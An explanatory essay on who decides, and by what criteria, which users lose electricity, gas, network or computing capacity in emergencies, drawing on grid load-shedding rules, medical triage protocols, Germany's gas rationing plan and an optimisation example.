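# Automated versus human-governed allocation of scarce infrastructure capacity during emergencies

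## What runs short in an emergency, and what has to be decided

Emergency capacity allocation is the practice of deciding who keeps electricity, network capacity or computing power when a region has too little for everyone. The shortage may follow a heatwave, a storm, an equipment failure or an attack, and it may last minutes or weeks. Some users will lose service, and it has to be decided which ones, for how long, and whether a person, a program or a rule written years earlier determines this. Electricity companies have detailed procedures for such shortages, so most of the practical examples come from the grid. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors and philosophers have long argued over which patients should get scarce hospital beds.

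### How each resource runs short

An alternating-current grid holds very little energy in reserve. Generators across a region turn in step, at a speed that sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in Australia and Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which widens the gap and can bring down the whole system. To prevent this, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main grids, keeps load shedding as a last resort, deliberately disconnecting some customers to bring demand back in line with supply. According to AEMO's *Load Shedding* (2022), a public fact sheet, this comes after the operator has called on all available generation,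 paid reductions in demand and emergency reserves.

The shortfall in an emergency can be small. On 8 February 2017 the temperature in Adelaide reached 42 degrees, and at peak demand customers in South Australia were drawing 3,085 megawatts (MW). AEMO's *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017) put the available supply, including what the state could safely import, at 3,046 MW. The gap was 39 MW, a little over one per cent of demand. Cables from the neighbouring state of Victoria were carrying the difference, and one of them, Murraylink, was running above its limit. Nothing had failed yet, but if a particular line in New South Wales had failed next, voltage in western Victoria would have collapsed. Under national rules, AEMO had 30 minutes to remove that risk. It spent 35 minutes looking for extra generation, found none that could start in time, and ordered a cut in customers'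 power.

Communications networks fail through congestion. A mobile phone mast can carry a limited number of calls at once, and its owner sizes it for an ordinary busy hour, not for everyone in the district calling at the same time. Once its channels are full, new calls do not connect, and these can include calls to an ambulance service unless the operator has reserved some capacity. Data traffic degrades more gradually. Routers queue packets and discard what does not fit, and people who retry add to the load. An emergency also tends to reduce capacity just as demand rises, because masts and exchanges need electricity. *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists three collapses of Cuba's national grid among the causes of lost connectivity in the first quarter of 2026.

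Computing power can run short when a data centre stops and its work has to move elsewhere. Most organisations now rent machines from cloud providers, which keep spare capacity so that neighbouring sites can take over from one that fails. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge* that Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, warned that losing one site hardly matters but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. The disruption in this case stayed local, so his warning is more about a risk than about what happened.

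A milder version of the problem occurred in London on 20 October 2026, when the outside power supply to the building that houses one of Google's three London zones was disrupted. Google Cloud (2026) reported that moving the affected work elsewhere caused delays and errors across the whole London region, including zones that had never lost power. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales went down, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026).

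These shortages are linked. *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that power is still the leading cause of serious data-centre outages. Even a very brief fault can trigger a long interruption. Google Cloud (2026) traced one of almost 15 hours in the Netherlands in July 2026 to a three-millisecond voltage drop, after which protective equipment cut the supply. Whoever decides which districts keep electricity may therefore also be deciding, perhaps without knowing it, whose phones and payment systems work.

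### Three separate decisions

Allocating scarce capacity in an emergency involves at least three decisions. Someone has to set the criteria, which define what counts as harm, whom to protect, and in what order the others lose supply. Someone has to apply those criteria to the case at hand by working out how much capacity to cut and from where. And someone or something has to carry out the result by opening a circuit breaker, slowing a class of traffic, or stopping a machine. A different body, or a different mix of people and software, can be responsible for each decision. The terms "automated" and "human-governed" are therefore informative only when it is clear which decision they describe.

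Australia separates these decisions unusually clearly. In the National Electricity Market (NEM), which covers the eastern and southern states, each state's minister appoints a Jurisdictional System Security Coordinator. The coordinator tells the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) which loads are sensitive and in what order to cut the others, according to AEMO's *Overview of Emergency Management in the NEM* (2020). This duty comes from the Australian Energy Market Commission's *National Electricity Rules Chapter 4* (2021). AEMO decides how much to cut and for how long. The companies that own the wires work out the local details and operate the switches.

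AEMO's *Manual Load Shedding Standard* (2019) describes the chain of command. The coordinator writes a schedule of sensitive loads and a priority order for all other loads. AEMO may not cut some of the sensitive loads without the coordinator's approval. The transmission company, which runs the high-voltage lines, turns these schedules into a plan and reviews it every year. When AEMO needs a cut, one of its controllers phones the transmission company. The controller there reads the instruction back, then phones the distribution company, which runs the local lines.

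The network companies have some discretion. Within the coordinator's schedules, the plan must prefer blocks of customers that controllers can disconnect with the fewest remote commands, so ease of switching can determine who loses power. Because companies disconnect customers in blocks, a company that must shed at least 100 MW will usually shed somewhat more.

In South Australia the Office of the Technical Regulator, a government body, draws up the order of cuts after consulting the network companies. *Is your power out?*, from the state's Department for Energy and Mining, links to the resulting list of feeders. A feeder is a distribution line serving one area, usually the smallest unit that a controller can switch off remotely. Cuts normally rotate between groups every 30 to 45 minutes, and the group that has gone longest without a cut goes first. Feeders that supply major hospitals, emergency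 centres, prisons or large sewage works are not on the list. In Victoria, as of December 2022, AEMO itself held the coordinator's role, with advice from a working group of government and network companies, so one body decided both how much to cut and in what order.

The 2017 heatwave shows why it helps to keep the three decisions apart. AEMO told ElectraNet, the transmission company, to shed 100 MW. ElectraNet passed the order to SA Power Networks, the distributor, which began cutting supply seven minutes after AEMO's direction and disconnected about 300 MW. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity spot prices above $5000/MWh* (2017) attributed the excess to an error in the distributor's load-shedding software. SA Power Networks said in a statement published in The New Daily's *SA load shedding was excessive* (2017) that the system had been indicating only 86 MW, and that its controllers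 raised the alarm within ten minutes. Customers using some 200 MW lost supply because of a fault in the last step, carrying out the order, and not in the priority order or AEMO's figure.

Cloud companies tend to make all three decisions themselves. After the drone strikes, AWS prioritized core services and the tools customers need to back up their data and move it elsewhere (ThaiCERT, *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East Disrupt Cloud*, 2026). In London, Google restored existing work before it accepted new work, according to a company statement in The News International's *Google confirms cloud outage ‘mitigated’ after ‘power event’ disrupts banks, courts* (2026). In both cases the owner of the machines chose the order and carried it out. British financial regulators later asked Google for more information.

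### Degrees of automation

AEMO defines manual load shedding as an interruption in which a person intervenes to open a breaker, but that person may do so through a computer, by sending a command from a control room many kilometres away. Automatic shedding needs no intervention once a network company has armed the scheme. It is useful to go beyond this split and distinguish four degrees of automation.

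The simplest form of automated allocation is a fixed relay, a device that measures one quantity and opens a circuit when the reading passes a preset value. Under-frequency relays, for example, do this when grid frequency falls. Engineers choose the circuit and the value in advance, and the relay acts before anyone can respond to a sudden failure. South Australia's Department for Energy and Mining reserves manual shedding for when there is "time to make selective choices" about who loses power.

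In the next arrangement, an optimiser advises a person. An optimiser is a program that finds the allocation that minimises or maximises a stated quantity, called the objective function, under stated constraints. A utility might use one to minimise the number of customers disconnected while cutting at least 100 MW, keeping every hospital supplied and keeping every line within its limit. The program returns a list of feeders to disconnect, which a controller accepts, changes or rejects.

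The same optimiser acts alone once engineers connect its output directly to the breakers, and nobody can refuse the result before customers lose supply. Even when the optimiser only advises, a controller with two minutes and several hundred feeders on the screen may do little more than press "accept", so advising and acting may be hard to tell apart in practice.

A further degree of automation is a learned policy, a decision rule that a machine-learning system acquires from data or simulation without anyone writing it out. An auditor can read an optimiser's objective and constraints and rerun the calculation, but has to infer a learned policy's priorities from what the system does in a range of test cases. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans its own steps and operates other software, could combine several of these degrees, for example by collecting outage reports, running an optimiser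 and then sending the commands.

Even modest automation can suffer from software faults. The Adelaide software does not rank high on this scale, because it was carrying out a human order using a list drawn up by people, but it still cut three times as much as it should have.

### Principles for choosing

In medicine, triage means sorting patients by stated criteria when there isn't enough of a resource to meet every patient's need. Hospitals do a version of it every day. For disasters and pandemics, health authorities also write crisis standards of care, which are formal rules for when resources are too scarce for the usual standard of treatment. Some of these rules assign triage to a team separate from the treating doctors.

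*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009), a standard catalogue of allocation criteria, sorts eight principles into four groups. Each group has a counterpart in infrastructure.

**Saving the most** can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life, and the two measures can favour different patients. Persad and colleagues compare one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years with three 70-year-olds who would live ten years each. Treating the three older patients saves more lives but only 30 years of life, compared with 60 for the younger one. Grid planners must also choose a measure. They can minimise the number of customers cut off, the energy not delivered, or the money lost, which they calculate from the estimated cost of each unit of electricity not supplied (the "value of lost load"). Minimising the number of customers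 cut off favours blocks of flats, while minimising the money lost may favour a factory.

**Help the worst off.** In hospitals this often means treating the sickest first. Persad and colleagues reject that rule because it ignores how much good the treatment will do and neglects people who will fall ill later. Emanuel and Persad's later list, reproduced in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues*, replaces it with a broader preference for people disadvantaged by income, race or other characteristics. A utility would follow this principle by sparing a poor district where few residents have another way to keep cool.

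A lottery **gives everyone an equal chance**, and first come, first served is supposed to do the same. Persad and colleagues accept the lottery but reject the queue because wealthy and well-connected people reach the front sooner. Google's preference for existing work over new work resembles a queue, though it also avoids interrupting anyone twice. South Australia's rotating list comes closer to giving equal chances.

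**One principle gives priority to people whose work saves others.** Persad and colleagues call this instrumental value. In a severe fuel shortage, South Australia's government aims to supply police, ambulances, fire services and doctors first, and AWS applied similar reasoning to its backup tools. But almost any group can claim to be essential. According to SA Power Networks' *Load shedding*, the exemptions in South Australia extend to the central business district and major shopping centres. The danger to crowds in lifts and underground car parks might justify that, but the case is harder to make than for a hospital. A related principle, reciprocity, rewards past sacrifice, and a utility might use it to spare customers who gave up power in the last emergency.

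An invented case shows how these principles diverge. Suppose a utility must shed 10 MW for an hour, and switching off any one of four feeders would do it. Feeder A serves 9,000 flats, B serves 3,000 homes in a poor district, C serves 2,500 homes and the pumps that supply half the city's water, and D serves 4,000 homes in a well-off suburb. A program set to disconnect the fewest customers picks C, which cuts off half the city's water. If the utility protects the pumps, the program picks B. If it also protects the poor district, the program picks D, and will pick D again in every later shortage until the suburb's residents ask why the flats are never disconnected. Rotating the outages answers that complaint, but sometimes cuts off 9,000 households when cutting off 4,000 would have been enough.

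Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough and that any acceptable system must combine several. Their own combination, which gives younger people priority, remains contested, as *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* points out. Their more basic claim that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation" also applies to engineering criteria. Whoever decided to count customers instead of megawatt-hours in the example above made a moral choice, perhaps without realizing it.

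The comparison with medicine has limits. A liver can't be divided among four patients, so fairness there has to mean equal chances, but four districts can share an outage by each going without power for 45 minutes. A controller also knows almost nothing about the thousands of people on a feeder, whereas a doctor examines the patient. Finally, load shedding always takes supply from people who already have it. The medical equivalent, withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another with better prospects, is among the most disputed acts in triage and is unlawful in some European countries, according to *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*. A short power cut is far less serious than that for most households, but it could be very similar for someone on a ventilator at home.

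There are three main positions on who or what should make these decisions. The first is that named people should apply published criteria to each emergency and be accountable for the result. The second is that an optimiser should compute the allocation and, where waiting for approval would do too much harm, carry it out. The third is that rules and contracts fixed beforehand should determine who loses capacity, leaving as little as possible for any person or program to decide during the emergency.

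## The case for a named committee with published criteria

A committee is worth defending when its members apply criteria published before the emergency and put their names to the result. They can give one criterion more weight than another when circumstances call for it, whereas a controller following a fixed priority order must take the next entry, whatever it is. They may also use an optimiser, provided they have the knowledge and time to reject its answer.

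### Why leave room for judgement

One reason to use a committee is that nobody can foresee every shortage. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, German companies wanted to know in what order they would lose gas if deliveries stopped. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, refused to draw up a list. It argued that the right order would depend on how full the gas stores were, the weather, demand in the rest of Europe and how much customers had already saved. A ranking that suited a freezing week with half-empty stores could do needless damage in a mild week.

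Better forecasts would help with that problem, but they would not settle conflicts of value. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the two difficulties in *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who write rules cannot anticipate every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided how to trade one purpose against another in cases they never imagined. Suppose a rule puts homes ahead of laundries, and then an epidemic leaves the hospitals without clean sheets. Even if the people who wrote the rule had foreseen the epidemic, they would still have needed to decide how many cold homes a supply of clean sheets is worth.

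The people who lose out are also owed someone who can answer for the decision. Suppose a baker's stock spoils because his street's power was cut to keep other streets supplied. He can ask a committee member whether anyone knew about the cold stores on his street, and the member can admit a mistake or promise to do better next time. A printout showing that this allocation had the lowest total cost only explains how the result came about. Defenders of automation reply that the engineers who chose the objective function can give reasons too. But those reasons concern the function in general, and the engineers may have written it years before anyone had this street in mind. The reply is a good one wherever the committee does not look at individual cases either, which is common on an electricity grid.

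### The Seattle dialysis committee

Discretion alone does not make a committee defensible. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm between treatments, so repeated dialysis could keep people with failed kidneys alive for years. The dialysis centre that opened there had far fewer places than the region had patients. Doctors first excluded applicants they considered medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven chose among the rest.

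Shana Alexander described the committee in *Life* magazine in November 1962. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They served anonymously and had no written criteria. They discussed applicants' income, marriages, dependants, education, emotional stability and future potential.

David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, a doctor and a law professor, complained in 1968 that the committee's members had measured applicants against their own middle-class values and favoured people who were active in churches and scout troops. An applicant who suspected this could not question the members, who were anonymous, or check the decision against any written criteria. Anonymity does protect members from desperate relatives, and the lack of written criteria leaves them free to respond to whatever they learn about a person. The selection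 of dialysis patients largely ended after 1972, when Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance programme, to almost everyone who needed the treatment.

Naming the Seattle members and publishing their criteria would have fixed different problems. Critics could have challenged published criteria, but as long as the members stayed anonymous, none of them would have had to explain a decision that departed from those criteria. Naming the members without publishing criteria would have let people question them, but the members could have justified a decision with almost any reason.

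### Accountability for reasonableness

A published criterion can still be a bad one, and publishing it will not persuade people who reject it. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article about American health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that reasonable people do not share principles precise enough to settle such cases. They may still agree on a fair procedure and accept its results when they lose. Daniels and Sabin called their procedure "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions.

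The publicity condition requires decision-makers to make both their decisions and their reasons public. A published list of the feeders that may lose power therefore meets only half of this condition, unless it comes with an explanation.

The relevance condition requires decisions to rest on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet varied needs with limited means. A utility could spare a shopping centre from a power cut because people might be trapped in its lifts, but not because the owner is a valuable customer.

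Daniels and Sabin also require a way to challenge decisions and to revise them, and the policies behind them, in light of new evidence or arguments. Their enforcement condition requires voluntary or state regulation to ensure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Relevance is the weakest of the four conditions. It rules out bribery, favouritism and prejudice, but someone still has to choose among the defensible criteria that remain. Fair-minded people disagree about whether a patient's age is relevant, for instance, and the procedure gives them no way to settle the question. Ruling out the worst criteria is a modest result, though the Seattle committee would have failed all four conditions.

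### A triage protocol from start to finish

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals and health departments wrote procedures that come close to meeting these requirements. One of the most detailed is the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), which covers intensive-care beds and ventilators.

A hospital may activate the protocol only if demand has overwhelmed its critical care capacity, or soon will, despite every effort to expand it. It must also have tried and failed to move patients to other hospitals in the region. Under the Washington State Department of Health's *Triage Teams Operational Guidebook* (2021), only the state can bring crisis standards of care into force, so hospitals there cannot take this step alone.

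After activation, a triage officer, rather than the treating doctor, decides who gets a bed. The officer is normally a critical care or emergency doctor, and works with a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. This separation makes the decision more objective and leaves the treating doctor free to argue for her patient. Triage officers may not apply principles of their own. They work shifts of no more than 13 hours and try to complete each first assessment within 90 minutes.

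The officer then works out a priority score for each patient, with low numbers going first:

- between one and four points for the risk of dying in hospital (one point for a risk below 25 per cent, four for a risk above 75 per cent);
- four more points if doctors expect the patient to die within a year even after surviving the present illness;
- one point off for an essential worker in a job with a high risk of infection;
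- one point off for someone who lives in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood.

Three invented patients show how the scoring works. A bus driver with a 60 per cent risk of dying gets three points, minus one for her job, for a total of two. An accountant with a 30 per cent risk also gets two. A retired teacher with a 20 per cent risk gets one point, plus four for end-stage cancer, and comes last with five. If there is one bed, it goes to the younger of the first two, provided their ages differ significantly. Otherwise the triage officer draws lots.

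Anyone can check this arithmetic, and it contains a small error. The scale is supposed to run from 1 to 8, but an essential worker from a disadvantaged neighbourhood with a low risk of dying scores 1 − 2 = −1. The error is harmless because such a patient would go first anyway. By contrast, nobody outside the Seattle committee could have found even a serious mistake in its reasoning.

The protocol fixes the scoring criteria but lets hospital leaders and triage officers judge which scores qualify for a bed. They meet at least twice a day to decide this, based on the number of free beds and the number of patients they expect over the next few days. A patient with a score of five might therefore get no bed on Monday but be eligible on Thursday.

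Patients receive beds for a trial period. The triage team reassesses everyone in intensive care and, if others are waiting, withdraws treatment from patients who have become substantially worse. It may not take a ventilator from someone who depended on one before falling ill.

Families and clinicians can appeal, but on narrow grounds. They can object to an initial decision only if the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tiebreaker. They can appeal a withdrawal of treatment to a separate review committee of at least three people, which may meet by telephone and decides by majority. They cannot use either route to object to the criteria themselves. A team from outside the triage committee periodically examines the outcomes for differences by race, income or disability.

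The Washington State Department of Health separated the roles further. Under its guidebook, the triage team sees a form with a tracking number and clinical facts, but never the patient's name, race or address. The team places each patient in one of five levels according to their chance of leaving hospital alive, and someone outside the team then assigns the beds. In the department's example, 50 patients need 35 beds. The first three levels contain seven, 13 and 11 patients, who take up 31 beds and leave four for the 17 patients in the next level. Among those 17, patients who already have a bed keep it unless they are getting worse. Pregnant patients follow, then people from the most vulnerable neighbourhoods, and a random draw settles the rest. The team signs its decision, and the form stays in the patient's medical record. Seattle's committee, by contrast, knew a great deal about the applicants,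 who did not know who its members were.

The two protocols also disagree. Pittsburgh uses age to break ties, whereas Washington considers it only where it affects the chance of survival. Pittsburgh calculates the risk of death with a statistical score that its authors consider fairer to Black patients than the usual one. Washington bars clinicians from using any such score to judge a patient's response to treatment, because it considers most of them biased. Both positions are defensible, and doctors and patients can argue about them because they are published. In Washington, a clinician can also ask the state's medical advisory committee to change the forms in light of new clinical evidence, which is closer to what Daniels and Sabin meant by revision than Pittsburgh's appeals are. How consistently triage teams apply such rules is a separate, empirical question.

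### Germany's federal load distributor

For infrastructure, the closest counterpart to a triage team is the German *Bundeslastverteiler*, or federal load distributor. Germany's emergency plan for gas has three stages: early warning, alert and emergency. In the first two, gas companies deal with the shortage mainly through the market. If the federal government declares the emergency stage, the Bundesnetzagentur becomes the load distributor and can order customers to use less gas or none.

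By March 2022 the agency had trained 65 specialists for a gas crisis staff and another 65 for an electricity crisis staff. They could work in shifts around the clock from a situation room with its own power and water supply, with some spare staff in case of COVID-19 infections. The agency had rehearsed a gas shortage in a national exercise in 2018.

Members of parliament from the party Die Linke questioned whether that was enough people. They pointed to an earlier official figure of 12 to 15 staff per shift and doubted that so few could examine cases one by one across the country. The federal government replied in September 2022, in *„Der Notfallplan Gas“ und Einzelfallentscheidungen bei einer Gas-Mangellage*, that it planned five shifts, which for a staff of 65 comes to 13 people each. It added that largely automated tools would prepare the decisions, so the staff would probably spend most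 of their time contacting companies. Germany's model of human judgement therefore also relied on software to handle the caseload.

The law protects households, hospitals and other social services, and gas power stations that also heat homes. These customers should keep their gas for as long as possible, but the government expected them to give up the part they use for comfort. It also declined to exempt whole industries. It pointed out that a company that makes an irreplaceable medicine also burns gas for other purposes, and that exempting the entire company would lose the gas saved by cutting those other uses.

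The agency's refusal to rank customers did not leave it without a plan. In the Bundesnetzagentur's *Lastverteilung Gas* (2022), published that May, it repeated that there could be no fixed order for individual customers or industries, but it described a conceivable order for its own measures. A year later, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Lastverteilung Gas* (2023), it set out a fuller sequence:

1. A company that runs long-distance pipelines reports how much gas an area lacks.
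2. The load distributor orders the owners of stored gas to release it, which might gain 72 hours or more. It may also tell protected customers to cut their comfort use.
3. It orders large metered customers, of which Germany has about 40,000, to reduce consumption by a common percentage. There are exceptions for protected customers and for cases where a cut would endanger life, plant, animals or the environment.
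4. For the 2,500 or so largest customers it can then set different reductions for different companies, up to a complete ban.

These steps can follow one another quickly or overlap. Cutting off a whole section of the network is among the last resorts because it affects every kind of customer alike and takes a lot of effort to reverse.

Only the fourth step needs a committee. It covers few customers, but they matter a great deal. In *Energy rationing*, a presentation for the agency, Vespermann (2023) reported that the 2,500 largest customers had used 45 per cent of Germany's gas in 2021. He also explained that software would estimate the damage from each possible cut and identify the least damaging ones, and the load distributor would then decide.

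For those decisions the agency published six criteria: the urgency of the shortage, the size of the plant and its consumption, the notice it needs to shut down safely, the expected economic damage, the cost and duration of restarting, and the plant's importance to the public. It did not weight them because, it argued, no permanently valid ranking follows from the law, the principle of proportionality or the facts. A company's managers therefore know that restart costs count, but they cannot tell whether these will outweigh a competitor's larger workforce. Two shifts could also decide the same case differently, and both could claim to have followed the criteria.

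In one of its more definite rules, the agency decided to credit companies for gas they had already saved. Clean Energy Wire's *German grid regulator to take into account company saving efforts* gives an example. If the agency orders a cut of 20 per cent and a company has already reduced its consumption by 15, the company has to save only another five. Without such a rule, a company that expected rationing would do best to waste gas before rationing began.

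The procedure meets most of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. According to the Bundesregierung, crisis staff would document how they assessed each company's information, and companies could challenge an order in court. A challenge would not suspend the order, however, so a company would have to stop production before the court heard its case. The law names the responsible agency but not the staff member who chose between two factories, though this is still more than Seattle offered.

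Information was the weakest part of the plan. In May 2022 the Bundesnetzagentur admitted that if the emergency came within weeks, it could do little more than order equal percentage cuts, distinguishing at most between industries. It did not yet know enough about individual companies, and the data platform meant to fix this did not open until October. A committee with wide discretion but little information ends up treating everyone alike, and a simple rule could do that without a committee.

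Germany never had to put the plan fully into use. The government declared the early-warning stage on 30 March 2022 and the alert stage that June, but it did not declare the emergency stage during the supply crisis. Germany's experience shows that a state can build such a body and publish its criteria within about a year, but not whether 13 people on a shift would have made good decisions.

### Supercomputers for pandemic research

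A committee decided real cases when it allocated computing power to researchers during the pandemic. In March 2020 IBM, the White House science office, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, whose members gave researchers free time on their supercomputers and cloud services. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped run the consortium, describe how it worked in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*.

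The organisers published five criteria: the likely benefit for the response to COVID-19, technical feasibility, the need for a supercomputer, the team's experience with such machines, and the amount of computing required. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, they kept applications to three pages. A panel of scientists judged the merits of each one. A second group, from the organisations that owned the machines, matched the successful projects to suitable computers. The host then opened an account for the researchers, typically within a day or two. An executive board with named members had the final say.

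The consortium's website opened on 23 March, the first application arrived the next day, and the first project started on 26 March. Paul Dabbar, a senior Department of Energy official, told the trade publication DCD that scientific review generally took about three days, compared with about three months for a typical grant. Brase and colleagues attribute much of this speed to the consortium's use of an existing National Science Foundation system, which already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year. By the time they wrote, the reviewers had considered more than 200 proposals and the consortium had supported over 115 projects.

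Brase and colleagues concede that the projects closest to patient care, which could have helped soonest, were less successful than the basic science. They suggest that the causes were the medical groups' inexperience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data and weak links to front-line services. One of the published criteria favoured groups with supercomputing experience, so the criteria may have added to the problem.

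The consortium also had an easier task than a grid operator. Its reviewers allocated donated computing time, so the applicants they rejected lost nothing they already had. Existing users did lose out, because the machines had been busy before the pandemic. OODA Loop, a technology news site, lists delays to other science and engineering projects among the drawbacks of such a diversion. But the reviewers did not choose which of those projects would wait. The consortium is good evidence that experts can apply published criteria within days, but much weaker evidence about how a committee handles taking capacity away from existing users.

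By the time the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium stopped accepting requests on 1 May 2022, its organisers wanted something permanent. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, drew on the consortium's experience to propose a standing body that could mobilise computing power in any national crisis. Brase and colleagues compared the proposed reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which the US government can call on commercial airliners. Members would sign agreements beforehand, hold regular exercises, and have procedures ready for ranking projects in a crisis. Because the consortium had started without formal agreements, it could support only work that researchers were free to publish, which excluded much of what drug companies do.

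Progress since then has been slow. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a one-day exercise in August 2024 in which federal officials worked through two imagined crises. IDA, the research institute that ran the exercise, noted that the reserve still needed formal policies and procedures. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes the reserve as a pilot office, and the latest activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025. The reserve has yet to allocate computing time in a crisis, so in another emergency organisers could again have to assemble a committee in a week.

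### Where the medical comparison fails

Medical triage is the best-developed version of the committee model, but parts of it do not apply to infrastructure. Where an electricity operator can rotate outages, it can follow a published rota and does not need a committee to decide whose turn it is. Judgement is still necessary for users to whom even a short outage does lasting harm, such as a factory whose molten glass would set in the furnace. Gas is closer to medical triage, because restarting a network takes so much work that operators cannot rotate outages between districts every hour, and those who lose supply may lose it for days.

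A controller who disconnects thousands of people with one switch cannot give each of them the individual assessment that the University of Pittsburgh promises its patients. The controller also cannot use Washington's precaution of hiding patients' addresses, because a feeder is a set of addresses and the controller has to know which. Under Germany's gas plan, the load distributor can weigh the circumstances of a steelworks because it has its own meter and can receive its own order, but can only send households a general instruction and hope that they comply. A committee's judgement is worth most where it can cut off users one at a time, which for gas in Germany means a few thousand large customers and for electricity depends on what the local company can switch.

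The most serious difference is that infrastructure users depend on one another, whereas turning one patient away from intensive care does not normally interrupt another's treatment. Cutting off a gas-fired power station can black out a city, so the Bundesnetzagentur put power stations whose loss would endanger the electricity supply at the very end of its 2022 list. It also gave the example of a large bakery, which might look like any other factory until someone in the region explains that no other bakery could supply the area.

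Scoring users one at a time, as a triage team scores patients, can lead to the wrong cuts when one user depends on another. For example, a load distributor might have to save ten units of gas by cutting off one of three factories that each use ten. Without gas, a glassworks would lose €2 million a day, a furniture maker €4 million and a drug company €9 million. If the distributor ranks them by their own losses, it cuts off the glassworks. But the glassworks makes the only bottles that the drug company can use, so both stop and together lose €11 million a day, compared with €4 million if the distributor had cut off the furniture maker.

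A committee can avoid this mistake only if it knows who supplies whom. The Bundesnetzagentur wanted to consider supply chains and whether Germany could import the missing goods. In May 2023 it reported that it lacked the necessary information, the legal means to get it, and the technology to process it.

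## The case for automated optimisation

A program could avoid the glassworks mistake by comparing whole allocations instead of single factories. With three factories, a person who knows which factories supply the others can compare the three possible cuts on paper. With 300 feeders, there are more possible combinations of cuts than atoms in the observable universe, and each combination changes the flow on the lines that stay in service.

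Supporters of optimisation start from that arithmetic, but they also argue that an optimiser applies one formula to every district, whoever lives there, using numbers that somebody had to write down. Anyone who programs an optimiser has to state how much each factor counts, whereas the Seattle committee never had to say how much a steady job or a place on the church council was worth against another applicant's three children. However, a program is no better than a committee at estimating unrecorded facts.

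### Four feeders and a 60 MW shortage

In its simplest form the problem has one yes-or-no choice for each feeder. Let xᵢ be 1 if the utility cuts off feeder i and 0 if it does not. Pᵢ is the feeder's load in megawatts, and cᵢ is its value of lost load in dollars per megawatt-hour. For a one-hour cut of at least S megawatts, the program has to

minimise Σ cᵢPᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ Pᵢxᵢ ≥ S, with every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

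The first sum is the cost of the cut and the second is its size. Suppose a utility is 60 MW short for an hour and can switch off any of these four feeders:

| Feeder | Load | Cost per MWh | Cost of a one-hour cut | Hours already cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 MW | $4,000 | $120,000 | 0 |
| B | 30 MW | $2,000 | $60,000 | 6 |
| C | 30 MW | $3,000 | $90,000 | 0 |
| D | 60 MW | $2,400 | $144,000 | 2 |

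A controller who cuts the cheapest load first would start with B. That yields only 30 MW, so she also cuts D, the next cheapest, for a total of 90 MW at a cost of $204,000. The optimiser cuts only D, which yields exactly 60 MW for $144,000. It leaves B connected, even though B has the lowest cost per megawatt-hour, because no other feeder is cheap enough to make up the missing 30 MW. A good controller would notice this with four feeders, but probably not with several hundred.

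Now suppose there is a hospital on D. The utility fixes D's x at 0, and the program cuts B and C, at $150,000. But B's customers have already lost six hours of supply. If the utility also rules that no feeder may lose more than six hours in total, the program cuts A and C instead, at $210,000. The loads and the software were the same each time, so the cuts changed only because people had changed the criteria.

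Comparing the three totals also shows that the six-hour limit costs nothing on its own, because D has lost only two hours and remains the cheapest choice, but costs $60,000 once the utility protects the hospital. A committee that drafted the two rules at separate meetings could easily miss this. A program can calculate the cost of every combination of rules, which is useful even if people keep the final decision.

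A utility might prefer a softer rule that adds a charge for each hour a feeder has already lost. With D protected, cutting B and C then costs $150,000 plus 180 times the charge (30 MW times six hours), while cutting A and C still costs $210,000. The program cuts A instead of B once the charge passes about $333 per megawatt-hour for each past hour. Managers may dislike stating such a figure in public, but if they ever spare a feeder because of its past outages, they are already acting as though they had one.

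An optimiser treats two feeders with the same load, cost and history the same way, even if the mayor lives on one of them. However, when two allocations cost exactly the same, a solver may return whichever it reaches first, which can depend on the order in which an engineer entered the feeders. A utility that wants to give feeders equal chances has to add a random draw.

The values of cᵢ are a bigger worry. If the utility bases them on what customers would pay to avoid an outage, a rich district will look more expensive to disconnect than a poor one, and the program will cut off the poor district every time. Formulas in real use have had this kind of flaw.

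### What the network allows

The four-feeder example treats a megawatt saved in one place as equal to a megawatt saved in another, but on a real grid the lines must also be able to carry the freed power to where it is short. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) sets out a fuller version of the problem, known as minimum load shedding. The program chooses the output of every generator and the size of the cut at every load. Total supply must equal the remaining demand, each generator must stay within its range, and no line may carry more than its limit. Operators can also give important loads a higher weight. Sundar and colleagues say grid operators routinely use some variant of this calculation to restore damaged networks.

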